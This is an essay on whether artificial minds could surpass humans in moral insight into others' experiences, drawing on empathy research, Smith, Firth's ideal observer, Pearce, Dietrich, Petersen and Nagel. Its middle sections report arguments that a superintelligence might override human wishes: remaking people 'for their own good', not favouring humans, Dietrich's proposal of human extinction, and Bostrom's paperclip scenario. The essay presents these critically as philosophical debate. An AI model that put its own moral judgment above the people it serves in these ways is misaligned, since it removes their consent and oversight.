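# Whether artificial minds could have greater moral insight into others' experiences than humans

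## What the question asks, and how well people know each other's experience

Whether artificial minds could have greater moral insight than humans into others' experiences is a question in ethics and the philosophy of mind that also involves a good deal of psychology. Moral insight means a reliable grasp of what matters morally in a situation and what ought to be done about it. Some philosophers and futurists hold that a machine could know other beings' experiences more fully than people do, and would therefore judge better how to treat them. Critics answer that a machine without feelings cannot have such knowledge, or that having it would not make a mind wise, kind, or entitled to decide anything.

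Pain in hospitals is a convenient test of how well people know each other's experience. In an emergency department, the triage nurse judges how much pain a patient is in and decides how soon he will see a doctor. It is ordinary for the nurse to rate the pain a point or two lower than the patient does. In *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, which compared the scores of 100 patients and 36 nurses, patients rated their pain at triage at 9.13 out of 10 on average, and nurses rated it at 7.60.

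Suppose the hospital now puts a machine beside the nurse. It takes in the man's voice, face and pulse, and has the records of many thousands of earlier patients. Anyone who thinks this machine should have a say in his care is probably relying on three claims. The first, about knowledge, is that the machine could come closer than the nurse does to knowing what the man is feeling. The second, about judgment, is that whoever knows the pain better will judge better what to do about it. The third, about authority, is that if the machine does judge better, its verdict should carry weight with the nurse, the hospital and the man himself.

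People often conflate knowing what someone feels, judging well what to do about it, and having the authority to decide, but one doesn't guarantee the next. A machine might correctly rate a man's pain at 9 out of 10 and still be a poor judge of whether to give him a strong opioid when he has a history of addiction and a quieter patient is waiting behind him. Even if it judged that well, the man could still refuse the drug, and most people would think the refusal was his to make.

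The nurse can know where the man's pain is, what causes it and what it makes him do, but the man also knows how it feels. Philosophers use "what an experience is like" to mean this felt side of a state, as opposed to its causes and outward signs. They call a being sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Access here means any way of coming to know what another being is experiencing, from guessing from a frown to directly sharing the state.

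Psychologists make a related distinction between cognitive empathy, which is correctly identifying what another being thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling something like what the other feels because the other feels it. An experienced nurse, for example, may recognize pain well but feel very little of it. Perspective-taking is the activity of imagining a situation as another person sees it, whether or not this leads to a correct answer. Researchers usually measure success by empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's judgment of someone's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report. Meadors (2014), in *Rethinking Empathic Accuracy*, treats empathic accuracy as closely related to cognitive empathy and cites work by Zaki, Ochsner and Bolger in which affective empathy appeared unrelated to accuracy. If that holds generally, sharing someone's feelings does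 not guarantee an accurate judgment of what they think or feel.

### Four routes to another's experience

People ordinarily infer what others are experiencing from their words and behaviour. The nurse hears the man say "nine", sees him bent over, and reasons from what she has learned about such patients. She does not need to feel anything herself, but the signs must be clear enough for her to interpret, and someone must already have learned what experiences such signs indicate.

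In simulation, the observer instead uses their own mind as a model of the other person's. The nurse remembers her gallstones, imagines herself in the man's position and notes what she feels. The method works only to the extent that the two minds are alike, and it helps little if the observer has never had a similar experience.

Another way to estimate what someone is feeling is to record their brain activity with electrodes or a scanner. A program interprets the recording using what it learned from earlier ones, each paired with a person's report of what they felt. This works even when someone hides their feelings, but it still depends on self-reports, because the program has no other standard to learn from. If the people in the training data described their pain badly, the estimates will have the same fault.

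The most direct way to know another mind's experience would be to share or copy it, so that one mind had the other's pain, through a link between two brains or a reproduction of the relevant activity. Nobody can do this today. Even if someone could, the pain might not stay the same in a mind with different memories and fears.

The routes open to an artificial mind depend on what kind it is. Present language models are programs trained on enormous quantities of text, and can now handle images and sound too. They work by inference. Whether they have any experience is unsettled, so a case for their insight cannot rely on it. A sentient machine, if one were possible, could also simulate others' experience from its own pleasures and pains, though these might be very unlike human ones. An emulated brain would be a working copy of a particular brain in a computer, and linked brains would exchange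 signals without speech or gesture. Emulated and linked brains are the candidates for sharing and copying. Writers on the subject do not always say which kind of mind they mean, though evidence about one kind may not apply to another. For example, a language model's high score on a test of reading emotions is no evidence about what an emulated brain could feel, and an argument that linked brains would share their suffering is no reason to trust a chatbot's insight.

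### Smith on changing places

The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith gave the classic account of how people understand each other's feelings without direct links between their minds. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argued that even if our brother is on the rack, as long as we are at ease "our senses will never inform us of what he suffers". Only imagination can give us an idea of his suffering, and it can copy only the impressions of our own senses. We picture ourselves enduring the torment, enter "as it were into his body", and come to feel something weaker than his agony but not altogether unlike it. Smith called this sympathy, a word he used for fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy. His concept combines perspective-taking (imagining ourselves in the other person's situation) and affective empathy (the feeling that follows), which psychologists now distinguish.

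On this account, sympathy depends more on a person's situation than on the emotion they show. When a stranger is in a rage and we don't yet know what provoked him, we tend to sympathize with the people he is shouting at. Even grief moves us only a little until we get an answer to our first question, "What has befallen you?"

Smith also saw that imagining ourselves in another person's place can mislead us. We pity a man who has lost his reason, though he laughs and sings and has no idea of his condition. A mother who hears her sick infant moan adds her own terror about the future to what Smith took to be only momentary discomfort. We feel sorry for the dead because they lie in a cold grave. In each case, observers bring too much of themselves, especially their knowledge and foresight, to the other person's situation, and so feel a misery that the other person does not.

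Near the end of the book, Smith describes a more demanding exchange, in which we imagine being the other person as well as being in their circumstances. A man consoling a friend whose only son has died considers what he would suffer if he really were that friend, not what he would suffer if he kept his own character and profession and lost a son of his own. A man can likewise sympathise with a woman in labour, although he cannot imagine suffering her pains as himself. Smith used these examples to argue that sympathy is not a disguised form of self-love, because the man grieves entirely on his friend's account.

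The two passages may not fit together. Imagining oneself in another person's situation takes a description of the circumstances and one's own reactions, which are always available, but imagining being that person takes their history, temperament and body. If imagination can copy only the observer's own sensations, it is hard to see where this material would come from. The triage nurse who pictures her own reaction to an inflamed appendix is doing the easier task, and she will misjudge the patient's experience whenever the patient is more frightened than she would be, or has had worse pain before. Much of the hope people place in artificial minds is that one might properly imagine being the other person.

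Smith thought that to approve of another person's feelings as suitable to their object is to imagine oneself in that person's situation and find that one fully shares them. On this view, a mistake in imagining leads directly to a mistake in moral judgment. Later philosophers proposed a closely related idea, the ideal observer, a fully informed and impartial judge whose reactions they took to determine what is right.

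### How closely people read each other

To judge whether machines could do better, we need to measure how well people do. Nurses are a reasonable place to start because they judge pain every working day. At triage, nurses' scores were lower than patients' on average, but this doesn't establish that the nurses were missing anything, because a nurse who has seen severe burns may keep a score of 9 for worse cases than a patient does. Correlations are more informative because a constant difference in how people use the scale doesn't affect them. A correlation of 1 would mean that nurses' and patients' scores rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was 0.61 at triage and 0.37 in the department's clinical area, so the nurses could tell greater pain from lesser, but with a lot of error.

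*Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* draws on 165 ratings from 75 intensive care patients who were able to report their pain. The attending nurse's rating came within one point of the patient's 73 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a researcher who also rated the patients. But a third of the patients gave scores of 4 or higher, and only 18 per cent of the nurses did. Nurses agreed with patients easily when the pain was mild, and made the harmful mistake of rating it too low mostly when patients found it unacceptable.

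Pain scores capture one dimension of an experience. Measuring how well people understand someone's other thoughts and feelings proved harder. Early tests compared questionnaire answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* points out that two people who both ticked the middle of every scale would get a high score for empathy even if neither understood the other.

William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, helped to revive the field by asking people to guess the content of each other's thoughts. In the procedure he described in an interview with Adrian Bye, two people talk while a camera records them. Immediately afterwards they watch the tape in separate rooms, stopping it wherever they distinctly remember having had a thought or feeling and writing it down. Then each watches the tape again. This time it pauses wherever the partner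 stopped it, and the viewer writes a best guess at what the partner was thinking or feeling. The laboratory awards points for how closely each guess matches the partner's own entry, and averages them into a score from 0 (no idea) to 100 (a perfect match).

Ickes put strangers at about 20 on this scale, against a baseline of around 5. Close friends score about 30, only about ten points more, even after years of friendship. Married couples do as well as best friends or slightly better, and hardly anyone scores much above 60. Ickes gave these round figures in a conversation. Near misses earn points too, so a score of 20 does not mean that a stranger gets one thought in five right.

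Ickes offered two explanations for the ceiling. One is that people do not show everything they think, so observers must work from imperfect cues. The other, which he found more interesting, is that evolution did not favor perfect mind readers, because they might have given strangers what their own children needed. He admitted that he did not know how to test this second explanation. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reviews two experiments that support the first. Gesn and Ickes found that observers who only heard a conversation did about as well as those who saw and heard it, and both groups did much better than those who watched it with the speech muffled. Hall and Schmid Mast found that even observers who only read a transcript did better than those who watched without sound. Observers also score higher when the person on the tape is saying what he is thinking,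 so their accuracy depends partly on him and not only on their own skill.

In their own experiment, Hodges and Kezer had 326 White American students guess the thoughts of young men from the Middle East in filmed interviews. Students whose guesses stayed close to the men's spoken words were more accurate. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, students who relied on stereotypes of Middle Eastern men were also more accurate, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had expected. Listening to someone's words and knowing what people of a certain kind tend to think are both forms of inference, and have little to do with imagining oneself in another person's body. A machine could in principle do both with far more material than any person has.

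Willingness also affects accuracy. Ickes told Bye that men scored lower than women until researchers paid them for accuracy, and then they did just as well. In another study, married men watched a woman describe the troubles in her marriage to a therapist. When she became distraught, men with no history of abusing their wives reported sympathy, and the more sympathy they felt, the more accurately they read her. Abusive men reported contempt at the same moments and were much less accurate. Some human error plainly comes from a lack of attention or goodwill, so the scores of 20 and 30 don't show how well people could do if they tried.

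### Imagining and asking

Most people believe we should try to understand others as Smith described, by imagining ourselves in their place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley report that about 68 per cent of 336 people surveyed online predicted that participants who took this approach would do better on tests of understanding. The psychologists then ran 25 experiments to test that prediction.

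Each experiment instructed a randomly chosen group of participants to adopt the other person's perspective. The rest received no instruction or were told to use whatever strategy they liked. In fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers using standard tests. They named the emotion in photographs of faces or postures, chose one of four words to fit a pair of eyes, sorted genuine smiles from fake ones, or judged whether people in short videos were lying. In nine more, participants had some knowledge of the person they were judging. Romantic partners predicted each other's opinions and favourite activities, strangers who had just introduced themselves predicted each other's taste in films, jokes or art, and business students acted out a performance review and guessed what the other side thought of it.

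Across all 25 experiments, the instruction lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). In the first fifteen experiments, the perspective-takers reported trying harder to see through the other person's eyes, and they took longer to answer. They also became less self-centred. In a story where a girl moves her sister's violin while the sister is out, they were less inclined to expect the sister to look in the new hiding place, which only the reader and the girl know about. Relying less on their own perspective, a known source of error, did not make their guesses more accurate. Sometimes the self-centred guess is the better one. Eyal and colleagues cite a study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses more accurately by assuming that the spouse agreed with them.

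The finding that deliberately imagining another person's perspective doesn't improve accuracy is well supported, because the researchers tried many kinds of test. The evidence that it reduces accuracy is weaker. Of the sixteen comparisons in the first fifteen experiments, three showed a statistically significant loss and one a significant gain, and the gain came on the same smile test that had produced a loss one experiment earlier. Among couples and new acquaintances, the loss appeared when the researchers measured the size of the errors, but not when they counted exact hits. The control groups were also predicting other minds, and no doubt some people in them imagined the other person's perspective without being told to, so the experiments measure only the effect of extra, deliberate imagining. In the photograph tests, the right answer was the expression that a model had posed, so the results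 are little evidence of how well people know what others feel.

The results bear on Smith's two kinds of exchange. Under the standard instruction, participants answered as if they were the other person. In several of the experiments, participants in another group had to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they themselves did, which is close to imagining oneself in the other's situation. That group projected its own views much more strongly. Neither instruction reliably changed participants' accuracy compared with giving no instruction.

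The last experiment added the option of asking the partner directly. The team recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, and had one partner predict the other's agreement with 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

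| What the predictor did first | Exact hits out of 20 | Average miss, in scale points | Hits the predictor believed he or she had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

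Random guessing would get about 3 predictions exactly right. People who had been with their partner for ten years got two more than that, and five minutes of asking questions nearly doubled the score. (The drop in exact hits among those who imagined could be chance, but the increase in their average miss probably is not.) People can be expected to do better after hearing the answers, and the benefit was limited to the statements the couple had discussed, which the designers of the questionnaire had chosen to be unrelated to one another. Predictors in every group believed they had got far more right than they had (right-hand column), and those who had asked were barely more confident than those who had guessed, so people seem to have little sense of when they know what another person thinks and when they are making it up.

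Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley that supports the same conclusion. Participants guessed how someone felt about a series of evocative pictures. They were far more accurate when they saw the picture than when they watched a video of the person's face, yet they greatly overestimated how much they could tell from faces. These results suggest that Smith was right to ask what has befallen the sufferer. If these findings are a guide, a mind trying to understand others' experience better than people do would gain more from better information about their situations, and from their own words, than from a more vivid imagination.

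Asking people what they feel has limits. Some people lie, some do not know their own minds, and others cannot answer. The comparison of nurses' and patients' scores in intensive care had to leave out every patient who could not report a number. Infants and animals can never report one, so claims about what they feel cannot be checked against their own reports.

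## The case that fuller access would make a mind morally wiser

Smith thought that we misjudge people when we misimagine what they feel. A mind that never misimagined others' feelings would avoid at least one common kind of moral mistake, perhaps even with infants and animals. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that full access to others' experience would help make a mind an authority on how to treat them. The best-known version of this claim comes from a paper about the meaning of moral words.

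### Firth's ideal observer

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth tried to say what people mean when they call an act right or wrong. He wanted the words to mean the same thing whoever uses them, so that "stealing is wrong" is more than a report of the speaker's own attitudes. His solution, which Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, was a formula that defines each ethical term by the reactions of an imagined judge, the ideal observer. Suppose the triage nurse says it would be wrong to leave a man with a burst appendix in the waiting room. On Firth's analysis, she means that any ideal observer would react to leaving him there with something like disapproval.

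Firth's observer has six attributes. He is omniscient about every fact except the ethical ones, which the definition is supposed to determine. He is omnipercipient, so he can imagine all those facts vividly and at once. He is disinterested, with no personal stake in the outcome, and dispassionate, with no special feelings for particular people. He is consistent, so he doesn't react differently to the same act on different days. He is otherwise a normal human being. Firth admitted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

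Firth left love and compassion off his list of the ideal observer's traits. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes his reason. Firth thought that a compassionate man may be a better person but is not necessarily a better moral judge. The value of compassion to a judge "seems to lie in the qualities of knowledge and disinterestedness" that go with it, and the ideal observer already has both. This is probably where the case for access is strongest, because if Firth was right, someone who knew exactly what everyone was going through and had no favourites would not judge any better for also being kind.

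Firth required the ideal observer to know every fact, even though a hospital case depends on only a few, because he saw no safe way to ask for less. A fact is relevant if knowing it would change the ideal observer's reaction, so defining the observer by relevant facts would be circular. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, suggested starting with an observer who knows nothing and adding facts one at a time, keeping those that make a difference. Firth replied with the example of a man who marries one woman while engaged to another. An observer who learns of the marriage before the engagement will not react to the broken promise, so the test will wrongly discard the fact of the marriage.

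Campbell repairs the test by running it on every combination of facts in every order, and counting a fact as relevant if removing it ever changes the observer's reaction. Nobody could run all these tests, but the procedure shows that "relevant" can have a definite meaning. The repair also brings the ideal a little closer to what an artificial mind could achieve. To judge the man in the waiting room, a machine would need to know the experiences that bear on his case, and could ignore most of what anyone else has ever felt.

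### Why facts were not enough

An observer who knew every fact would already know that the man's pain was a nine. Firth added omnipercipience because he thought people could know such things and still fail to respond to them. An omnipercipient observer pictures every fact, and the consequences of every possible act, "just as vividly as he would if he were actually perceiving them all". Firth wrote that "practical moralists" had often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination, and that some had suggested we treat strangers worse than brothers largely because we cannot imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly.

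Firth's observer must also imagine everyone's experiences vividly at the same time. A nurse who has just been bending over a groaning man has his pain vividly in mind, but she knows the quiet patient behind him only from a chart. She might sympathize fully with each if she attended to them in turn, but she has to choose between them, and she is likely to favor the one whose pain is more vivid to her. Firth's observer has both pains fully in mind when he compares them.

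Campbell notes that Firth gave no more detailed argument than this, and offers a reconstruction: I know from my own case that kindness is usually pleasant and hatred unpleasant. When I imagine other people's experiences, I notice that theirs are like mine. Since I am no more important than anyone else, their experiences matter as much as mine do. Campbell objects that the premise that I am no more important than anyone else doesn't come from imagination. In Firth's theory it has to come from other attributes, particularly disinterestedness.

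Campbell also doubts that a good judge needs this sort of imagination. He likes beetroot chips, and a friend who loathes them sometimes buys him a packet. The friend may never have imagined enjoying them, but he cares about Campbell and knows that Campbell likes them, and that is enough. Campbell's own version of the theory therefore replaces omnipercipience with benevolence. His observer knows the facts about everyone's welfare and cares about everyone impartially.

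This is a good objection to Firth, but it does less damage to the idea that access matters. The friend knows about the chips because Campbell can tell him or reach for the packet, and Campbell's observer knows how much each experience contributes to someone's welfare because Campbell defines him that way. A real judge has to find this out. When the one who suffers is a newborn or a fish, we lack the facts about welfare, and only some form of access can supply them. The example does show that knowing how good or bad an experience is for someone might be enough, even if one can't picture it from the inside.

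### How access becomes authority

One can read an ideal observer's reactions as making an act right or wrong, or as fallible evidence of whether it is. Similarly, a jury's guilty verdict makes the defendant guilty in law, whatever he did, and is also evidence that he did it, though the jury can be mistaken.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, takes Firth's theory in the first way, so that acts are right because the observer would approve of them, rather than his approval being a response to rightness they already have. On this reading, access directly gives the observer authority, because omnipercipience is one of the attributes that make his reaction the standard. There is no independent rightness for him to be mistaken about. Someone who accepted that he had felt everyone's pain and had no favourites, but still asked whether he was right, would have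 misunderstood the word "right".

On the second reading, moral facts hold independently of anyone's reactions, and a well-placed observer is our best guide to them. Access to what everyone feels keeps that observer from approving a policy because he underestimated how much it hurts people. But he might still be wrong if he has some other defect or if what is right depends on something besides what people feel.

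The difference matters less for a machine than one might expect, because no machine will be omniscient or omnipercipient. Even if the ideal observer's reactions make acts right, a machine's reactions are at most evidence of how that observer would react. Firth also required the observer to be otherwise normal, because facts and vividness don't produce a reaction by themselves, and he relied on ordinary human psychology to produce one. A machine with superb access to human pain but an alien temperament might react to that pain with curiosity, and under Firth's definition this reaction would have no authority.

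The theory does support a claim about degrees. Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher whose criticism Kawall discusses, objects that we can guess the observer's response only so far as we can approach his standpoint, and that omniscience and omnipercipience are very hard for us to imagine. Kawall answers that we can predict a bat's behaviour without having its sonar, and that our judgments come to match the observer's as we learn more about a case and notice our own biases. If so, a machine that knew more than we do about what the people in a case were feeling, and was less biased about them, ought to match the observer's judgments more often than we do. This would give it a modest authority, like that we already give to a well-informed friend. It would need both qualities, because a mind that learned more about people's feelings but stayed biased might move further from the ideal.

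Kawall quotes several merits that Brandt saw in the theory. It explains why sympathy has a proper place in moral thinking, why we value advice from people who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and why we give up earlier opinions when we see that they came from self-interest or a lack of information. These points describe how people actually treat moral advice, and I think they support the link between access and judgment better than Firth's remark about the causes of crime does. They don't decide between the two readings, because we would value the same advisers even if they were only good at finding the truth.

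Ben-Moshe thinks Firth idealized the observer so far that it is unclear how we could know the reactions of someone so unlike us, or why they should bind us. Like Smith, he prefers an impartial spectator built from ordinary social life, in which we learn to see ourselves as others see us and then correct for their ignorance and bias. Charles Taliaferro, a philosopher of religion, finds the ideal observer's likeness to God attractive. In *The Virtues of Omnisubjectivity*, a short comment on Zagzebski's work, Taliaferro (2025) suggests that her account of a God who grasps all subjectivity, and not only the facts that one can describe from outside, gives the ideal moral point of view a foundation that secular accounts lack. He does not argue for this at length. An observer who can imagine every experience has no reason to consider only human ones, and Taliaferro (1988), in *The Environmental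 Ethics of the Ideal Observer*, had earlier recommended the theory for environmental ethics partly because it is "not homocentric".

### Pearce's argument

Firth's observer is a device for defining words, but David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks that something like him could exist. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he calls it full-spectrum superintelligence, a mind that has mastered both the formal properties of minds, such as logic and the structure of their beliefs, and what their experiences are like. He expects it to come from our descendants, after they have rewritten their genes and merged with computers, because he denies that digital computers can feel anything.

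He begins with the obvious objection. Intelligence and benevolence look like separate things, and a brilliant but callous mind seems perfectly possible. Some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, and they know that their victims suffer. "They just don't care." Pearce's answer is that they don't know it well enough. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence includes representing the world adequately, and a representation can be more or less adequate.
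2. The feelings of other beings are part of the world.
3. A mind that fails to grasp those feelings is therefore ignorant of something real, and its failure is not merely a flaw of character.
4. A mind that grasped others' feelings as its own could not wantonly hurt anyone.

He concludes that "full-spectrum intelligence is friendly intelligence".

The claim about the world is the easiest to accept. A complete description of the hospital would have to include whether the man in the waiting room is in agony, which is as much a matter of fact as whether his appendix has burst.

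Pearce more or less admits that his claim about intelligence is partly a matter of definition. He says that any definition of intelligence is a stipulation, and offers a provisional list of six things that full-spectrum intelligence requires. The pattern-matching and mathematical skill that IQ tests measure is only one of them. Others include taking the perspectives of other minds and telling the important from the trivial. A critic could say that his argument is circular, because it derives benevolence from a definition that already includes it, or at least the beginnings of it.

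Gordon Worley, commenting on Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* on a website that reprinted this part of the paper, objected that people may empathize because they model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves. A superintelligence might model others differently, in which case there would be no reason to expect it to empathize. The site's author replied that an unfeeling AI could take over the world but would not be full-spectrum, because it would not understand every subjective point of view. This reply preserves the argument by restricting it to minds that meet Pearce's definition. He may have described a mind that would be good if it existed, but his argument does not show that the powerful minds people build will be of that kind.

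One argument is that callousness is a form of ignorance. Pearce thinks evolution left us all with an "egocentric delusion", the sense that the world centres on oneself. My headache seems more important than your broken leg in much the way that a nearby tree looks bigger than a distant hill. We are much worse at correcting for this bias than for visual perspective, because evolution favoured genes that made their owners put themselves first. He suggests that we may all be "quasi-sociopaths" by the standards of a better-informed mind.

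The abusive husbands Ickes described were both contemptuous of the distraught woman and bad at reading her, which fits Pearce's view that ignorance causes callousness. But their contempt may have stopped them from paying attention, in which case the callousness caused the ignorance. Pearce's argument also requires a demanding standard of knowledge, since he accepts that sociopaths know their victims suffer, and they can presumably say where it hurts and for how long. He thinks they lack an adequate representation of how the suffering feels, and he assumes that only a mind that feels something similar can have one.

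### Feeling it as one's own

Pearce models the last step on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which a person who sees someone else being touched feels a touch on their own body. He writes that such a person, on seeing you cut yourself, is liable to feel a stab of pain as acute as yours, and will take as much joy in your pleasure as you do. People take their own hand off a hot stove without needing a moral theory, and he reasons that if your burn hurt me in the same way, I would have the same immediate reason to stop it. Deliberate cruelty would then become almost biologically impossible. He calls the condition a "tantalising hint" of what a superintelligence could do, and proposes that people should one day engineer into themselves a form of it that covers every kind of feeling. Experiments can test how strongly people with the condition feel what they see, and whether it makes them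 kinder.

Pearce allows that a mirror-touch synaesthete could still do great harm, because she might be confused about what would help or unable to act rationally for the good of all sentient beings. For example, a mother who feels every prick of her child's injections might refuse the vaccine. So even Pearce does not think sharing feelings is enough. His superintelligence also needs formal intelligence to work out what would reduce the pain it feels.

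Pearce thought in 2012 that a better version of mirror-touch should soon be feasible through "reciprocal neuroscanning", in which two people would read each other's brains. This might seem to cure both ignorance and selfishness, and he quotes Longfellow's remark that if we could read our enemies' secret history, we would find enough sorrow there to disarm all hostility. But he also warns that many of our thoughts about each other are ill-natured. He expects that, unless people were permanently in the warm state that the drug MDMA produces, most would find mutual mind-reading traumatic and society would "collapse in acrimony rather than blossom".

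This serious qualification comes from the view's keenest defender. A nurse who could read the groaning man's mind would find his pain, but she might also find that he has a low opinion of nurses. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, the slides for a talk, Pearce goes further and says that partial and selective empathy makes for better interrogators and torturers. "'Imperfect' empathetic intelligence is dangerous", he concludes. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, because he claims only that complete and unbiased access would make a mind good. But then his argument doesn't establish that each gain in access is an improvement. A machine that read people twice as well as we do, but still imperfectly, might be more dangerous than one that hardly read them at all.

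### A mind that need not favour us

Pearce writes that a benevolent superintelligence's perspective-taking would no more favour humans than it would favour Aryans. It would feel what animals feel in farms and slaughterhouses, and he finds it unclear how such a mind could want humans, as "omnivorous killer apes", to continue in their present form. In the talk he asks whether we should build a superintelligence that is friendly to humans, which would lock in our bias towards our own species, or one that is friendly to all sentient beings. He plainly prefers the second, which he compares to Jain monks, who sweep the ground ahead of them to avoid treading on insects.

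Pearce also compares a superintelligence to parents. Adults set out to replace babies with adults by educating them, and nobody calls this killing babies. A superintelligence might likewise help humans grow up into something else. Pearce says it might "optimise your matter and energy into a blissful smart angel", but could never hurt you wantonly, whether by neglect or design.

Pearce's argument depends heavily on the word "wantonly", which means for no good reason. A surgeon who felt every cut would still operate, and we would want her to. But a mind that felt everything I feel, including my wish to stay as I am, might still conclude that I would be better off as an angel and make me one. Pearce's premises would not count this as wanton, though many people would call it a terrible wrong. If his argument works, it rules out cruelty and indifference, but it leaves open which harms a mind may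 do for someone's own good or for the good of others.

Few people would dispute that feelings are part of the world, and we can grant Pearce his broad definition of intelligence. The argument depends mainly on two other claims. The first is that a mind can adequately grasp a feeling only by having it or something close to it. The second is that a mind that had another's feeling would be moved to act on the other's behalf.

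Pearce doesn't really argue that a mind moved by suffering would also judge well. He assumes that such a mind would weigh all perspectives impartially and aim at the greatest well-being of all sentient creatures, which is a substantial moral theory. Access to others' experiences might make this theory more attractive, but someone who thinks that people have rights, or that we owe more to our own children, will want to know why feeling everyone's pain should change their mind.

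### Machines that reason better

Other writers expect machines to be morally better than people for reasons that have less to do with access. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, a chapter published in 2011, the Binghamton University philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that evolution gave us strong preferences for our kin, our group and our chances to mate, and that these cause much of our worst behaviour. He thinks education can improve us only up to a point, but a machine without that evolutionary past would not have these preferences.

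Moral growth, according to Dietrich, depends on what he calls the Copernican turn. A child learns that other people are real beings with their own fears, hopes and pains. The hard part is then to conclude that since I matter, and they are like me, they matter too. Humans have made this turn slowly and incompletely, but a moral machine would complete it at once and would know that slavery was wrong as soon as it considered the idea. Dietrich's conclusion is even harsher toward humans than Pearce's. He thinks we have a duty to build such machines and should then bring about our own extinction.

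Dietrich's case rests mainly on impartiality, but the turn he describes begins with recognising what others feel, and he says it also requires sympathy, a felt emotion that only a conscious being can have. He argues briefly that a machine of human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious "for free", because we are machines made of meat and are both intelligent and conscious. But the presence of both in humans does not show that intelligence always brings consciousness. It is also doubtful that every machine would be free of our evolutionary past, since a language model has no ancestors who fought over mates but learned from the writings of people who had such ancestors.

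Steve Petersen's argument does not depend on feeling. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) replies to Nick Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence with a trivial goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might turn everything into paperclips, including us. Petersen points out that even this goal is too vague to program in advance, because it leaves open whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if nobody is left to use it. The machine would therefore have to learn what its goal was.

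Learning a final goal seems impossible, because any standard for judging success would itself be the real goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning how well all the machine's aims and beliefs fit together. A coherent agent cannot treat its own future aims as a stranger's. But software can copy and divide itself, so it has no sharp boundary between its future self and a separate successor, or between itself and its predecessors, who include the people who designed it. To learn its goal, the machine must therefore consider what these predecessors wanted, and what the people connected with them wanted, until it is trying to reconcile the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks this "plausibly just is ethical reasoning" and notes that it comes close to ideal observer theories.

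I find the step about sharp lines the weakest. We can tell noon from midnight even though there is no sharp line between day and night. Similarly, a machine could see its designers' goals as distantly related to its own without giving them equal weight. Petersen grants that an agent might be perfectly coherent and still want to maximize suffering, and that his argument fails for a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

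Bostrom had earlier given a shorter argument of the same type in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. The argument depends largely on that opening condition. If moral questions are like hard problems in mathematics, a better thinker will do better at them, whatever it feels, but if they depend partly on feeling, as Dietrich believes, thinking alone may not be enough.

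An argument from reasoning has the advantage of not requiring a machine to feel anything, but the machine still needs access to other minds. Petersen's machine has to know what all creatures want before it can reconcile their goals, and some creatures, such as cows, leave no written record of theirs.

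## The case that a machine without feelings cannot have this insight

Petersen's machine could try to reconcile every creature's goals without ever having had a feeling. It might know that cows avoid electric fences and that people with kidney stones beg for morphine, and take both facts into account, though it had never felt pain. Many people suspect that such a machine would lack the knowledge it most needed, which is what pain feels like.

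They argue that to judge how badly we treat the man in the emergency department by leaving him in the waiting room, one has to know how bad his pain is. That means knowing what the pain is like, because its badness lies in how it feels, not in the number he gives the nurse. But nobody can know what pain is like without having felt pain or something close to it. They conclude that a machine that has never felt anything cannot know how badly we are treating him, however much it has learned about appendicitis.

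The argument covers only part of morality. An unfeeling machine could still notice that a hospital had broken a promise, or that someone had bribed his way up the waiting list. The argument also depends on how closely one's own experience must match the other person's. If it must be the same pain, most nurses also lack this insight into their patients, and Adam Smith was wrong to think that a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. If any unpleasant feeling is enough, a machine might qualify by having some faint discomfort unlike ours.

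### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known defence of the idea that only beings of the right kind can have some knowledge of experience. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, and presumably there is something it is like to do this. Nagel argued that if we imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down in an attic all day, we learn only what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

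Nagel thought we know something about a bat's experience. We believe that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, but we don't know the specific character of these feelings. The general knowledge may be enough for moral purposes. People who object to setting fire to a roost need to know that burning hurts bats, and roughly how much, but not what sonar is like. But Nagel also thought we understand another creature's point of view by extending our own. An unfeeling machine would have no point of view to extend, so it would be in a worse position than we are with bats.

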